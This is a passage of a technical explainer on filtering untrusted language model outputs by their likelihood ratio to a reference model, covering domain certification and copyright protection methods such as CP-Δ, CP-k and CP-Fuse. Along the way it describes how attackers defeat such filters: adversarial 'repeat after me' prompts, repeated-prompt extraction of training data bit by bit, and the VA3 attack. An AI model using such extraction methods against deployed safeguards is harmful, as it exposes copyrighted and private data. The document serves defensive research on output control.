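# Filtering language model outputs by their likelihood under a reference model

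## How a likelihood test turns into a guarantee

Likelihood filtering controls a language model's output at the moment it answers, using two models. The working model, which is capable but which its operators do not fully trust, writes a candidate answer. The reference model sets the standard for safe behaviour. It might be a small model trained only on medical questions, or a model that never saw a certain copyrighted novel. A program computes the candidate's probability under each model and releases it only if the working model's probability is at most a set multiple of the reference model's. If the candidate fails, the program draws another, and after a set number of failures it returns no answer, which is called abstention.

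In return, the operator gets a guarantee that the system's chance of producing a given text is at most a fixed multiple of the reference model's chance of producing it. In the basic version, no prompt can raise this limit, even one written by an attacker.

Testing alone does not supply such a number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. The model looked nearly safe with one answer per request, when 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% produced at least one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no one can compute the probability of harm exactly either, because the number of possible outputs is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the output length. For a vocabulary of 100,000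 tokens and answers 100 tokens long, that is $10^{500}$.

### The probability of a whole answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampler draws one of them. A special end token stops the process. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

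$$L(y\mid x)=l(y_1\mid x)\cdot l(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots l(y_N\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{N-1})\cdot l(\text{end}\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_N)$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the end token then has probability 0.8, the whole answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.072$. Long answers have very small probabilities (200 tokens at 0.5 each give about $6\times10^{-61}$), so software adds logarithms instead of multiplying. These small values are not a problem for the filter, because it depends only on the ratio of two such probabilities.

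A prompt changes every factor in the product. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". This sentence is an unlikely reply to a question about which animal drinks milk, a more likely reply to a question about what cows drink, and an almost certain reply to an instruction to repeat it word for word. Someone attacking an ordinary chatbot searches for a prompt that raises $L(y\mid x)$ for some unwanted $y$.

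Emde and colleagues therefore compute the reference probability without the prompt, as $G(y)$, so the attacker cannot influence it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, give the reference model the prompt. The algebra below is the same for $G(y\mid x)$, but the ceiling then depends on $x$. If a user pastes a passage into the prompt and asks the model to print it, the passage becomes likely under the reference model too.

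### The test and its proof

Rejection sampling is an old technique from computational statistics, which John von Neumann used, for drawing from one distribution by way of another. One draws a candidate from a distribution that is easy to sample, accepts or rejects it by a rule based on the ratio of the two probabilities, and repeats until something passes. In a likelihood filter the working model supplies the candidates. The hard rule releases $y$ if

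$$L(y\mid x)\le c\,G(y)$$

and rejects it otherwise. The number $c$ is the cap, the largest likelihood ratio at which an answer still gets out. Vyas and colleagues write it as $2^k$ and speak of $k$ bits. The system makes up to $T$ attempts, each with a fresh draw, and abstains if all of them fail.

Call the resulting system $M$. For every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,c\,G(y).$$

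The proof, which follows Emde and colleagues, has two cases. If $L(y\mid x)>c\,G(y)$, the rule always rejects $y$, so $M(y\mid x)=0$. If $L(y\mid x)\le c\,G(y)$, the system outputs $y$ at attempt $t$ only if it reaches that attempt, which has probability at most 1, and then draws $y$, which has probability $L(y\mid x)\le c\,G(y)$. Summing over the $T$ attempts gives the bound.

The argument holds for any $x$ and however the working model came to have its probabilities, even if it learned from poisoned data. It does require the $L(y\mid x)$ in the test to be the probability with which the sampler draws $y$. Operators often sample at a lowered temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and the test then has to use the adjusted probabilities.

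If a prompt makes the forbidden sentence very likely, the filter rejects the sentence, so the "repeat after me" trick fails. Emde and colleagues work out that, for a single attempt, the attacker's best prompt makes $L(y\mid x)$ as large as possible without exceeding $c\,G(y)$, which means the sentence must stay improbable to get through.

One awkward feature of the hard rule is its cliff edge. With a cap of 2, an answer with ratio 1.99 always passes and one with ratio 2.01 never does. Vyas and colleagues give a smooth rule that removes the edge by accepting $y$ with probability

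$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{c\,G(y)}{L(y\mid x)}\right).$$

Multiplying this acceptance probability by the chance $L(y\mid x)$ of drawing $y$ shows that a single attempt outputs $y$ with probability $\min(L(y\mid x),\,c\,G(y))$. This is again at most $c\,G(y)$, so the same bound holds for $T$ attempts. Among filters that only accept or reject the working model's candidates and respect the limit $c\,G(y)$ on every string, the smooth rule abstains least in a single attempt.

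### A worked example

Suppose only three outputs are possible: two acceptable answers, a and b, and a forbidden one, X. On some prompt, the working model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The reference model gives them 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, and the cap is 2.

| Output | Working model | Reference model | Likelihood ratio | Hard rule, one attempt | Smooth rule, one attempt | Smooth rule, three attempts |
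|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5559 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4999 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4169 |
| X | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| No answer | | | | 0.3 | 0.2998 | 0.0269 |

Both acceptable answers, a and b, have ratios below the cap and always pass. X has a ratio of 3,000, so the hard rule never releases it on this prompt. The smooth rule accepts X with probability $0.0002/0.3$, or once in every 1,500 times it is drawn, so a single attempt releases X with probability 0.0002. The bound for three attempts is $3\times2\times0.0001=0.0006$. The true probability is about 0.00028, because the system usually accepts a or b on the first or second attempt and stops.

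The last row of the table is the abstention rate. If $\varphi$ is the chance that one attempt ends in rejection, $T$ attempts all fail with probability $\varphi^T$. Here $\varphi=0.2998$, so the abstention rate falls from 30% with one attempt to 2.7% with three. The average number of attempts is $(1-\varphi^T)/(1-\varphi)$, or 1.39 for $T=3$. Allowing more attempts reduces abstentions but loosens the ceiling and takes more computation.

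If an attacker finds a prompt on which the working model always outputs X, then with three attempts under the smooth rule, the system outputs X with probability 0.0005999 and abstains in practically every other case. This probability is just under the bound, so the bound is close to tight.

The limit on attempts matters here because a system that faces hostile prompts has to be able to abstain. The copyright algorithms of Vyas and colleagues keep drawing until something passes, so their ceiling is instead $c\,G(y)/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on the given prompt. On the original prompt, $\nu$ is 0.7002 and the ceiling for X is 0.00029. On the attacker's prompt, $\nu$ is 0.0002 and the ceiling is 1. That ceiling is accurate, because a smooth filter with no limit on attempts will output X after about 5,000 draws on average. The hard rule would loop forever.

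Raising the cap moves the output from the reference model's distribution toward the working model's. At $c=0.6$ the smooth rule's accepted answers follow the reference model's distribution exactly, and 40% of attempts fail. At $c=3{,}000$ the filter passes everything, so the output is the working model's. The rejection rate at a given cap depends on how far apart the models are. Let $d$ be the total probability by which the working model exceeds the reference model, summed over the outputs where it does. In the example $d=0.2999$, all of it from X. Vyas and colleagues prove that the smooth rule accepts at least $1-d$ of candidates at any cap of 1 or more. For the hard rule they prove a weaker bound, $(1-d)/(1+d)$, which requires a cap of at least $2/(1-d)$. In the example this guarantees 54% acceptance at a cap of 2.86 or more, although the hard rule already accepts 70% at a cap of 2.

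These calculations don't measure harm. If X had been a correct and useful answer on a topic absent from the reference model's training data, the numbers would have been the same and the filter would still have blocked it. The false refusal rate, the share of acceptable outputs that the test rejects, depends on how well the reference model covers what users legitimately want.

### From one string to every harmful answer

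The inequality $M(y\mid x)\le T\,c\,G(y)$ is a per-string bound: it limits the probability of one exact text. Operators usually care about a forbidden set $F$, such as all texts that explain how to make a certain poison, in any wording. With a fixed cap, summing over the set gives an event bound:

$$M(F\mid x)=\sum_{y\in F}M(y\mid x)\le T\,c\sum_{y\in F}G(y)=T\,c\,G(F).$$

A small per-string bound can still allow harmful outputs often enough to matter. If there are a million ways of phrasing the same dangerous instructions, each with probability $10^{-10}$ under the reference model, then with $c=2$ and $T=3$ the per-string bound is $6\times10^{-10}$. The event bound, which covers all million phrasings together, is 0.0006. At that rate, 10,000 hostile requests could yield six sets of instructions.

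The last equality in the sum requires $G$ to be a probability distribution over finished texts, which token-by-token models do not always provide. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, describe a toy model that can enter a state from which it never reaches the end token. Its probabilities over all finite texts add up to one third, and the rest goes to endless sequences. They also prove that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, assign all their probability to finite texts. Any probability lost to endless sequences would only lower the upper bound.

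Leaving the end token out of the product is a worse mistake, because the product is then the probability that a text *begins* with $y$. Over all non-empty strings, these probabilities add up to the average length of a text, which may be several hundred, so the sum over $F$ would no longer be the probability of any event under the reference model. The step also fails if the cap grows with the length of the answer, as it does in Emde and colleagues' work, because $c$ can then no longer be taken outside the sum.

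Even where the event bound is valid, its value is hard to compute. Emde and colleagues call the sum over the forbidden set intractable because the set is exponentially large and nobody can describe it precisely. The filter does, however, replace a hard estimation problem with an easier one. To bound $M(F\mid x)$ directly for every prompt, an operator would have to find the worst prompt. If the reference model takes no prompt, $G(F)$ is a single number that the operator can estimate by sampling. If 10,000 texts sampled from the reference model contain nothing harmful, $G(F)$ is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, and the ceiling for the filtered system with $Tc=6$ is then 0.0018 on every prompt. That ceiling is useful, but the remaining risk is not negligible. If the reference model produces forbidden text one time in six, then with the same $Tc$ the bound $T\,c\,G(F)$ reaches 1 and no longer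 limits the risk.

Two standard measures of the distance between distributions express these limits compactly. For a distribution $P$ and a reference $Q$, with logarithms to base 2,

$$D_{\max}(P\,\|\,Q)=\log\max_y\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

If the max divergence is $k$ bits, no output or set of outputs is more than $2^k$ times as probable under $P$ as under $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is only the average log ratio of an output's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$, taken over outputs drawn from $P$, so individual outputs can have log ratios far above it.

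*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that one number bounds the ratio for both single outputs and sets of outputs. The ratio for a set is a weighted average of its members' ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The paper also shows that the KL divergence is never larger than the max divergence. In the worked example, before any filtering, the working model has a max divergence of 11.6 bits from the reference model, all of it due to X, and a KL divergence of 3.1 bits.

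### Where the test comes from

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the central property of the likelihood ratio in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Given two fully specified hypotheses about where some data came from, and a fixed rate of wrongly rejecting the first, no test detects the second more often than one that compares their likelihoods.

Machine learning researchers used the idea to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Bishop proposed in 1994 to treat such inputs as draws from a separate distribution and compare it with that of the training data. Simply flagging inputs with low likelihood under the trained model worked badly. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on DNA from known bacteria and found that its likelihoods barely separated known bacteria from unknown ones, scoring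 0.626 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The likelihood mostly tracked the proportion of the bases G and C in a sequence. Dividing it by the likelihood under a second model, trained on randomly mutated sequences, removed much of this effect.

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied the method to sentences addressed to task-based dialogue systems, which they described as its first use in natural language. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided a text's probability under a general pretrained model by its probability under a version fine-tuned on one domain. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with newsgroup posts as the familiar text and the SST-2 sentence collection as the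 unfamiliar text. Plain likelihood scored 0.008, an almost perfectly backwards ranking, while the ratio scored 1.000.

A filter uses the same ratio when a general model proposes answers and a narrow one serves as reference. But a detector tests text from outside, and its designer picks the cutoff to balance missed detections against false alarms. A filter tests text that the general model has just generated, and the numerator of the ratio is the model's probability of generating that text. The filter's cutoff therefore also limits how often a given text can come out, even when the ratio is a poor guide to whether the text is harmful.

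## Copyright: staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas and colleagues built the first filters of this family to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. Barak, one of those colleagues, gives an example of the problem in his plain-language account, *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Given the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, continued with the sentences that follow in the book. A programmer or designer who uses a model's output can't easily check for such copying, because generative models keep no record of where their outputs come from.

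In the United States and many other countries, a copyright holder who sues for infringement must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Independent creation is lawful. The US Supreme Court gave the example of two poets, each ignorant of the other, who compose identical poems. Vyas and colleagues applied this idea by comparing two models. If a model that never saw a novel would produce a passage nearly as often as the working model does, the working model's access to the novel made little difference.

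### Near access-freeness

Let $C$ be a copyrighted work in the training data, and let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without access to it. This is the reference model for $C$, and the rule that assigns such a model to every work is the safe function. A system $M$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$,

$$D_{\max}\big(M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{safe}_C(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le k.$$

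The definition also has a weaker form, in which the limit, $k_x$, varies with the prompt. The value of the guarantee depends heavily on which form is used.

Let $V_C$ be the set of all outputs substantially similar to $C$. The event bound then gives $M(V_C\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(V_C\mid x)$. This inequality holds for any set a court might choose, so nobody has to specify which outputs belong to $V_C$. The bound is useful only if the right-hand side is small. Vyas and colleagues expect the probability that a model that never saw $C$ reproduces it to shrink exponentially with length. If $\text{safe}_C(V_C\mid x)$ is $2^{-300}$ and $k$ is 20, then $M(V_C\mid x)$ is at most $2^{-280}$.

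They prove a similar bound for the KL divergence, which needs an extra assumption because it limits only an average. Suppose the log likelihood ratio of an output drawn from $M$ falls outside the range $(1\pm\eta)$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. If the KL divergence is at most $k$, then for any set of outputs $E$,

$$M(E\mid x)\le 2^{(1+\eta)k}\,\text{safe}_C(E\mid x)+\delta.$$

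The proof splits $E$ in two. Outputs whose log ratio is within the range satisfy the per-string bound with exponent $(1+\eta)k$, and the rest have total probability at most $\delta$. The $\delta$ term does not shrink with the length of the work. In the earlier three-output example, the unfiltered working model had a KL divergence of 3.1 bits, while the forbidden output X had a log ratio of 11.6 bits and a probability of 0.3. For any $\eta$ below 2.7, $\delta$ is at least 0.3, so the bound offers no useful protection against X.

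The most direct safe function is leave-one-out, which removes every data point that contains $C$ and trains a new model on the rest. This takes a separate training run for each copyrighted work. Vyas and colleagues also mention using a model trained on a small, carefully vetted dataset, or one trained only on data older than $C$. The method they develop needs only two models.

### Two models trained on separate halves

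The operator removes duplicates from the dataset, splits it into two disjoint shards, and trains two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, on one shard each. A work that appears in only one data point is in only one shard, so the model trained on the other shard was not trained on it and can serve as $\text{safe}_C$. Since the operator does not know which work a prompt might lead the system to reproduce, the system has to stay close to both models.

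The algorithm CP-Δ (CP for copy protection, Δ for the chosen divergence) does this by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for every output and rescaling:

$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the overlap of the two models. It equals one minus their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The numerator never exceeds either model's probability, so $M(y\mid x)\le q_i(y\mid x)/Z(x)$ for both models and

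$$k_x\le-\log\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1(\cdot\mid x),q_2(\cdot\mid x))\big).$$

An overlap of one half corresponds to 1 bit, and an overlap of 1% corresponds to 6.6 bits. Consensus sampling, a later method for groups of partly untrusted models, uses the same minimum in its simplest case.

Vyas and colleagues give an example in which two models have each memorised a different text and emit it half the time. The rest of the time, both draw from the same distribution of ordinary outputs.

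| Output | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text $C_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorised text $C_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All ordinary outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each model copies half the time, but the combination never does. The overlap is 0.5, so the bound is 1 bit, which is exact here because every ordinary output becomes twice as likely. If each model instead gave the other's text a probability of $10^{-30}$, the combination would emit each text with a probability of about $2\times10^{-30}$.

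For the KL divergence, CP-Δ replaces the minimum with $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$. The bound becomes $-2\log(1-H^2)$, where $H^2=1-\sum_y\sqrt{q_1(y\mid x)\,q_2(y\mid x)}$ is the squared Hellinger distance. In the example, the bound is 2 bits, although the true divergence is 1 bit.

Taking the minimum also keeps the output close to the original models. Vyas and colleagues prove that the combined model's total variation distance from either original is no larger than the distance between the two originals. If the originals differ by 1%, and that 1% is all memorised text, the combined model differs from each by about 1% and almost never copies.

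### Filtering a model trained on everything

Computing $Z(x)$ for whole answers would require a sum over every possible text. CP-Δ also leaves the operator with two models that each saw half the data. CP-k avoids both problems by filtering a working model $L$, which can be trained on the full dataset. It applies the hard rule against both shard models, accepting an answer if

$$\log\frac{L(y\mid x)}{q_i(y\mid x)}\le k\quad\text{for } i=1,2,$$

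and otherwise draws again. In bits, the earlier ceiling for unlimited attempts becomes a max divergence of at most $k+\log(1/\nu)$ from the safe model, where $\nu$ is the chance that a draw passes. The system's total variation distance from $L$ is at most $1-\nu$, and it needs $1/\nu$ draws on average, each scored under three models. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to the median of the larger of the two log ratios. Half of all draws then pass, and the retries add 1 bit.

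Their smooth-CP-k replaces the hard test with the smooth acceptance rule. With $q_1$ as the working model and $k=0$, it reproduces the CP-Δ distribution exactly, so CP-Δ behaves like a filter with no limit on retries. VALID, the domain filter of Emde and colleagues, adapts CP-k.

The split also extends to works that appear in up to $m$ data points, because dividing the data into $m+1$ shards leaves at least one shard without the work. Each model then trains on less data, and an output must be reasonably likely under all of them. If no output for a prompt has positive probability under every model, no near access-free system exists for that prompt.

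### The experiments on images and text

For their image experiment, Vyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs. They planted many copies of two other images in it to stand in for copyrighted works, and these copies made up about 2% of the enlarged dataset. They split the dataset into two shards, with each planted image in a different shard, and deliberately did not remove duplicates. They then trained three diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. One was trained on all the data and the other two on one shard each. All three visibly reproduced planted images.

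CP-k with $k=500$ accepted 96.5% of the full model's images. The log ratios formed two separate clusters, and the higher cluster contained exactly the images close to a planted image, so the filter removed the copies and almost nothing else. Vyas and colleagues found no copies among 2,000 images from the filtered system, which puts the true rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. The 3.5% rejection rate suggests that the unfiltered model would have produced about 70 copies in the same number of images.

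A cap of $2^{500}$ is meaningful because whole images have extremely small probabilities. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, and the best models of the time needed about 2.5 bits for each, or 7,680 bits per image. If the safe model assigns a planted image a probability of about $2^{-7680}$, the filtered system produces that exact image with probability at most $2^{501}\times2^{-7680}=2^{-7179}$. Part of the 500 bits may come from the filter's use of probabilities for the entire sequence of denoising steps, which it compares because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute for a diffusion model.

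The figure of $2^{-7179}$ applies only to a perfect copy. If each colour value could take any of five levels, and every resulting variant were as likely as the original under the safe model, the total for all the variants would still be only about $2^{-46}$. But a substantially similar image could also be cropped, shifted or recoloured, and Vyas and colleagues give no estimate for all such images. The two clean clusters are better evidence than the bound is that the filter worked in this case, but they come from an experiment with heavily repeated images and no attacker.

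For the text experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web pages, and applied CP-Δ to each token in turn. They measured cross-entropy loss, where lower means better prediction, and the average $k$ per token. The percentages express $k$ as a share of the average entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is.

| Parameters per model | Loss of one model | Loss with minimum | Loss with $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$ | Average $k$ with minimum (max divergence) | Average $k$ with $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$ (KL) |
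|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.70 | 0.508 (13%) | 0.166 (4.5%) |
| 350 million | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 0.228 (7%) | 0.058 (1.7%) |

Combining the models slightly improved prediction over the separate models, probably because it averages them. The comparison did not include a single model trained on both parts. The larger pair also had the smaller $k$, both in absolute terms and relative to entropy.

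Vyas and colleagues suggest, in what they call a crude interpretation, that the chance of copying a passage should fall exponentially with its length. Over 100 tokens, the 350-million-parameter pair accumulates a $k$ of about 23, while the negative log probability of a typical text under the safe model reaches about 320 in the same units. The interpretation assumes that $k$ stays near its average, which is least reliable for memorised passages. If $q_1$ gives the next token a probability of 1 and $q_2$ gives it 0.01, the minimum is 0.01 for that token and zero for every other. Rescaling raises 0.01 to 1, so the system always emits the memorised token. Later token-level methods, including CP-Fuse and Anchored Decoding, are meant to control this divergence more closely.

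### Works that appear in both shards

Splitting the data protects a work only if its text stays out of at least one shard. Well-known passages also appear in reviews, anthologies and fan sites, and a search for exact duplicates may miss these copies. If both models have learned a passage, it stays likely under the minimum of their probabilities, and $k$ is small because the two models agree. A low $k$ is therefore not evidence that the split kept the work out of one shard.

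Vyas and colleagues acknowledged that a data point omitted from the training data must not share copyrighted content with many of those that remain. They proposed grouping works by content or author before splitting the data, and expected the result to be approximate. Cohen (2026) points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that licensing doesn't solve the problem either, because a licensed parody in the training data can lead a model to copy the unlicensed original.

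Fictional characters are even harder, because US copyright law can protect the character itself, in any pose or style. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) discusses image models that draw a recognisable Super Mario without reproducing any particular training image. A character who appears in thousands of pictures will be in both shards unless someone has sorted the data by character.

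The filter can also be too strict. It may treat a fact found in only one shard like a copied paragraph, although copyright protects neither facts nor ideas. Cohen agrees with legal critics that guarantees of this kind can be both too strict and too lenient, but considers leniency the fatal flaw in a method that promises to prevent infringement.

### Verbatim copying within the definition

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Cohen proved that a system can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data word for word. The first proof, which concerns CP-Δ, uses a hypothetical training procedure that produces an ordinary language model and attaches a lookup table. The table lists every work in the training data under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. If a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it answers normally.

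Suppose a user asks for rhymed advice on getting through life, and the only match in the first shard is a children's book. Then $q_1$ returns the book with probability 1. The second model has no matching entry and gives the book's exact text a tiny probability, say $2^{-1000}$. The minimum of the two probabilities is $2^{-1000}$ for the book and zero for everything else. After rescaling, the system prints the book with probability 1.

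This does not contradict the theorem for CP-Δ, which allows $k_x$ to depend on the prompt. Here $k_x$ is 1,000 bits, so the ceiling is $2^{1000}\times2^{-1000}=1$. The unlimited smooth filter in the earlier example failed in the same way when its ceiling for X rose to 1. Cohen notes that CP-k sometimes runs forever on the same construction. A filter with a fixed cap and a limited number of attempts would abstain instead.

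A fixed $k$ still leaves a second gap, because the guarantee covers only one answer at a time. A user can collect a novel in fragments, each short enough to be fairly likely under the safe model. If the safe model has a tiny chance of printing the whole novel in one answer, a thousand prompts raise the upper bound on the chance of getting it that way only a thousandfold.

Cohen gives an example in which the entire training dataset can be recovered, even though the safe model outputs only fair coin flips, which contain no information about any work. The other model answers prompt number $j$ by flipping a slightly biased coin, whose bias encodes the $j$-th bit of the training data. With $k=0.1$, it gives the correct bit with probability 0.536. Repeating the prompt about 5,400 times and taking the majority answer identifies the bit with an error rate below one in a million, and doing this for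 every position recovers the dataset. For a whole number $k$ of at least 1, a single answer can reveal $k$ bits. At $k=500$, that is about 62 characters of text in a standard 8-bit encoding.

The counterexamples count against the definition even though nobody would train such a model by accident, because the definition's appeal was that it made no assumptions about how a model works inside. Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if one fixed strategy can extract works from any dataset using only their unprotected ideas. Near access-freeness allows tainted procedures, and Cohen argues that a sound definition must exclude them.

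Experimental evidence also comes from VA3, an attack that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi developed against text-to-image models. According to Cohen, the attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the image most similar to a target work. Repetition raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompt was specially optimised. Cohen finds the single-prompt rates more telling, since the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing copyrightable. Unlike CP-k, the tested filter accepted a fixed share of images, those with the lowest ratios, so its cap varied with the prompt. The results therefore provide little evidence about filters with a fixed cap.

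### Differential privacy and the clean room

Differential privacy limits how much any one data point can influence the result of a computation. A training procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one item and any set $S$ of possible trained models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in $S$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability for the other, plus $\delta$. This resembles near access-freeness, but Vyas and colleagues stress the differences. Differential privacy constrains the trained model itself and usually requires random noise during training. Near access-freeness constrains only outputs, so a model whose weights store the whole training set could satisfy it. CP-Δ and CP-k also work with any training procedure.

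Near access-freeness also limits increases in probability but not decreases. Suppose $q_1$ saw a certain image and produces it 1% of the time, while $q_2$ never saw it and produces it 0.01% of the time. For a second image the roles are reversed, and the models otherwise agree. CP-Δ produces each image about 0.0101% of the time, only 1% more often than the model that never saw it. A two-sided rule would also require each image's probability to stay close to the 1% rate of the model that saw it. Since the two rates differ by a factor of 100, no system could stay within a factor smaller than 10 of both.

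Vyas and colleagues argue that this weaker guarantee is acceptable for copyright. A few leaked bits can reveal a medical diagnosis, but copyright does not protect a short phrase.

Cohen returns to differential privacy to cover users who send many prompts. The resulting definition borrows from clean-room design, a reverse-engineering practice in which a team receives a description of what a product does but never sees the product. Any resemblance in the team's own version therefore comes from independent work. For each copyrighted work $c$, Cohen imagines training a new model on the same data without $c$ or anything derived from it, then letting the same user work with that model for as long as they like.

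A user is $\beta$-blameless if, for every choice of $c$, their chance of producing something substantially similar to an excluded work is at most $\beta$. A training procedure is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user of the real model copies a copyrighted work with probability at most $\kappa$. Someone who pastes a novel into the prompt and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition does not cover them.

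Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is golden, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Removing $c$ and its derivatives then removes at most one item. Differential privacy therefore limits the change in everything the user might produce, however many prompts they send. Adding up the risk over the $N$ copyrighted works represented in the data gives

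$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta.$$

Because of the factor $N$, $\beta$ must be very small. With $\varepsilon=5$, $\delta=0$ and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a $\beta$ of about $3\times10^{-9}$, and one who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs about $3\times10^{-17}$. Cohen's illustration gives looser values, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-15}$, which do not fit the formula. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can reach $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$, but admits that not even the user can check this.

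Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model. One with tens of thousands of items seems feasible and would suit fine-tuning an existing model. Cohen also proposes that when copying does occur, the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can establish by examining the data.

This guarantee covers long interactions, which near access-freeness does not. However, it lacks the main convenience of a likelihood filter, which is that an operator can add it to a finished model. The guarantee depends on how the model was trained and on data that someone has sorted by copyright.

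### What the guarantee could mean in court

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, object that near access-freeness misreads the law. In a passage that Cohen quotes, they argue that a person who copied a work has no defence in showing that they would have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that such a defence fails. If an output resembles a work in the training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, regardless of what another model might have done. On this view, any legal value of the filter comes from making similar outputs rare.

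An output filter also does not address claims about the model itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish regurgitation, in which a model generates a near-exact copy, from reconstruction, in which someone obtains the copy from the model by any means. A filter limits only regurgitation. According to Haviv and colleagues, Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it, and a German court adopted this view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Vyas and colleagues had conceded that their systems might contain a full description of the training data. They also excluded privacy, trademarks, patents and fair use from their claims.

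Haviv and colleagues, four of whom had earlier criticised deriving copyright rules from privacy mathematics, reject the idea that extracting a text from a model proves the model is a copy. They want researchers to assess outputs instead, and one of their four test questions is whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original work. A model trained without the work can provide evidence on that question, even if the answer is not a defence in itself. They report that no court had ruled decisively on infringing outputs by February 2026, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of them.

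## Spending a limited budget token by token

A filter that accepts or rejects whole answers can act only after the working model has finished generating one. Token-level methods adjust the probabilities before each token to keep the answer close to the reference model. Applying CP-Δ to each token in turn fails on memorised text, because the rescaling can make a memorised word certain again at every step. Later methods avoid this by tracking how far the text has already drifted from the reference model.

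### CP-Fuse: balancing two models

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, combine two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, trained on data with no copyrighted works in common. At each step their algorithm, CP-Fuse, chooses the next-token distribution $p$ that minimises the larger of two totals, one for each model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,q_i(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\big)+\log\frac{M(y_{<t}\mid x)}{q_i(y_{<t}\mid x)},\qquad i=1,2.$$

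Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $M$ is the combined system. The second term accounts for the history, which token-level CP-Δ leaves out. The solution is proportional to $q_1^{\alpha}q_2^{\beta}$, and a small grid search finds the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every token.

Suppose the text so far is more probable under $q_1$ than under $q_2$. Abad and colleagues prove that CP-Fuse then either picks a distribution under which the extended text has, on average, the same log probability for both models, or samples the next token from $q_2$ alone. So once CP-Fuse has output a few words of a passage that only $q_1$ has memorised, the weight shifts to $q_2$, which is unlikely to continue the passage.

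To test this, they fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on separate sets of 3,000 texts for 50 epochs, long enough for each model to memorise its set. They then prompted the systems with the beginnings of those texts. For texts from the first set, the table gives the average length, in characters, of the exact copies in the worst 5% of outputs.

| Texts | Model that memorised them | Model trained on the other set | Token-level CP-Δ | CP-Fuse |
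|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions | 1,470 | 43 | 273 | 70 |
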